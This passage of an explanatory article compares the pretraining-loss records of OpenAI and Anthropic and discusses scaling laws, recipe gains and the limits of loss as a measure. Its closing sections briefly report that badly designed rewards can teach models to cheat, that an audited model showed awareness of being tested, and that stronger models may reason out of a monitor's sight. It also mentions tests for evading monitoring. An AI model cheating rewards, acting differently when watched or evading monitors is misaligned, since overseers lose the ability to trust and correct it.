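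The difference remained after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, and also when the models could use more computation on each question. Still, many of today's strongest open models are very sparse, so high sparsity evidently does not prevent good reasoning. The result concerns how to use a limited budget, and the models in the study were far smaller than these open models.

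### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Scaling laws are also harder to use for forecasts over several years, because each law describes one combination of architecture, training text and training method, and developers keep changing these. Two companies have recently published records that show how much such changes can matter.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models, which are models that have finished pretraining but not later stages such as reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in AI comes largely from better predictors of text, and that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.

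Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. On the held-out sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra had 0.761, and an unreleased November model had 0.732. An ideal compressor would need 1.30 bits per token to store the code using GPT-4o and 1.06 using the unreleased model.

In their analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain found a roughly sevenfold acceleration in this record since early 2026. That figure depends on how the trend is drawn, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly fourfold to tenfold.

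On December 4, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan is the company's chief science officer and was first author of the 2020 paper on the scaling law for dense models. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article about the post. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

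| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

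A straight line from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended to November 2026, gives a loss of 0.248. The actual loss was 0.225, so the line predicts a little under 60% of the improvement after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The equivalent line for OpenAI predicts only about a seventh of its improvement since early 2026. Techkoll reports that METR also considers Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test text, so their loss values are not comparable.

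### What caused OpenAI's acceleration

The pace of research may not have changed as abruptly as the losses did. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the break in OpenAI's record. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. After solving its pretraining problems, the company could apply all of that research and quickly increase compute. gw considers this the default explanation, though not a certain one.

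Measurement may also account for part of the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the record may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so the loss per token rises by about 5% with no change in the model's quality. That would hide real progress in the early, flat part of the record. Mowshowitz also notes that the test sample is small, and mentions but doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement.

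Raschka would like to see a plot of loss against training compute, which would help to distinguish between these explanations. If the models since early 2026 lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, more compute would explain the drop, but if they lay below it, the recipe must have improved.

### Why better recipes do not refute the laws

One simple way to describe a better recipe is to suppose that it makes each unit of compute worth more. The law for compute-optimal models then becomes

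L = E + K · (gC)^(−γ),

where g is the factor by which the new recipe reduces the compute needed for a given loss. With the old recipe, g is 1. A forecaster who leaves it at 1 predicts correctly what more compute would do for the old recipe, and misses whatever the new recipe adds.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated this factor at a small scale. They took one open model recipe and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. They compared benchmark scores because the models were trained on different text, so comparing their losses on one test text would have been unfair.

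The two gains were largely independent, so they combine to a factor of about 44. If the same factor applied to loss, it would halve the reducible loss with no extra compute, given the corrected Chinchilla law's exponent of 0.178. A 2019 scaling law extrapolated to 2025 would not have predicted this reduction, even if it had been perfectly accurate for its own training recipe.

A factor of 44 in six years is about 1.9 per year, which is low compared with other estimates. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that changing the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Patel and Han argue that innovations such as MoE layers mattered mainly because they made much larger runs possible, so their experiments may understate the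 value of better models. The experiments may also overstate the value of better text, because large models have more capacity to spare for poor text.

Such improvements also weaken the link between a model's training compute and its ability. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, often far less. Magic estimates that matching its best model with DeepSeek V4 Pro's recipe would cost more than $100 million, while its own training run cost about $4 million. That estimate relies on a scaling law, since Magic extrapolated the curve for DeepSeek's recipe to calculate the cost.

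A fair test of a scaling law needs small and large runs that share a recipe. Otherwise, any missed forecast could be blamed on a changed recipe, and nobody could ever show that the law was wrong. The OpenAI and Anthropic records do not provide such a test, so they are not evidence for or against any particular law. Predicting the best model of 2028 requires a forecast of g as well as a scaling law, because the small runs provide no information about recipes that nobody has invented yet.

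### Kaplan's case for loss, and its limits

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki argues that loss covers many abilities in one number, does not reach a ceiling as quickly as a typical test, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Loss may also be an early sign of abilities that no benchmark yet measures.

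But Kaplan describes three drawbacks to using loss as a limit on AI development, as Pachocki proposed. The one that matters most for forecasting is that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. 机器之心 reports more such cases:

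| Model | Loss on its developer's test text | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the stronger o3.

Falling loss has also overstated gains in ability. When OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's index showed a matching acceleration. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Progress in that skill could raise scores while the loss barely moves, and slower progress could offset a falling loss.

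Another drawback of a limit based on pretraining loss is that a developer could deliberately raise its model's loss. According to Kaplan, it could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train partly on a goal other than predicting the next token. The finished model could still be just as capable after reinforcement learning. Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing, whereas lowering its benchmark scores would mean selling a worse product or lying. Loss records published under such a limit would therefore be less useful for forecasting than today's.

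Kaplan also fears that limiting pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan's preliminary evidence is misbehaviour scores from automated audits of four Claude models that had the same post-training. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have improved its behaviour in the audit.

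The opposite risk is that a stronger base model can do more without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models used as monitors to improve too. Anthropic proposes keeping loss as an early warning and combining it with capability scores measured after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.
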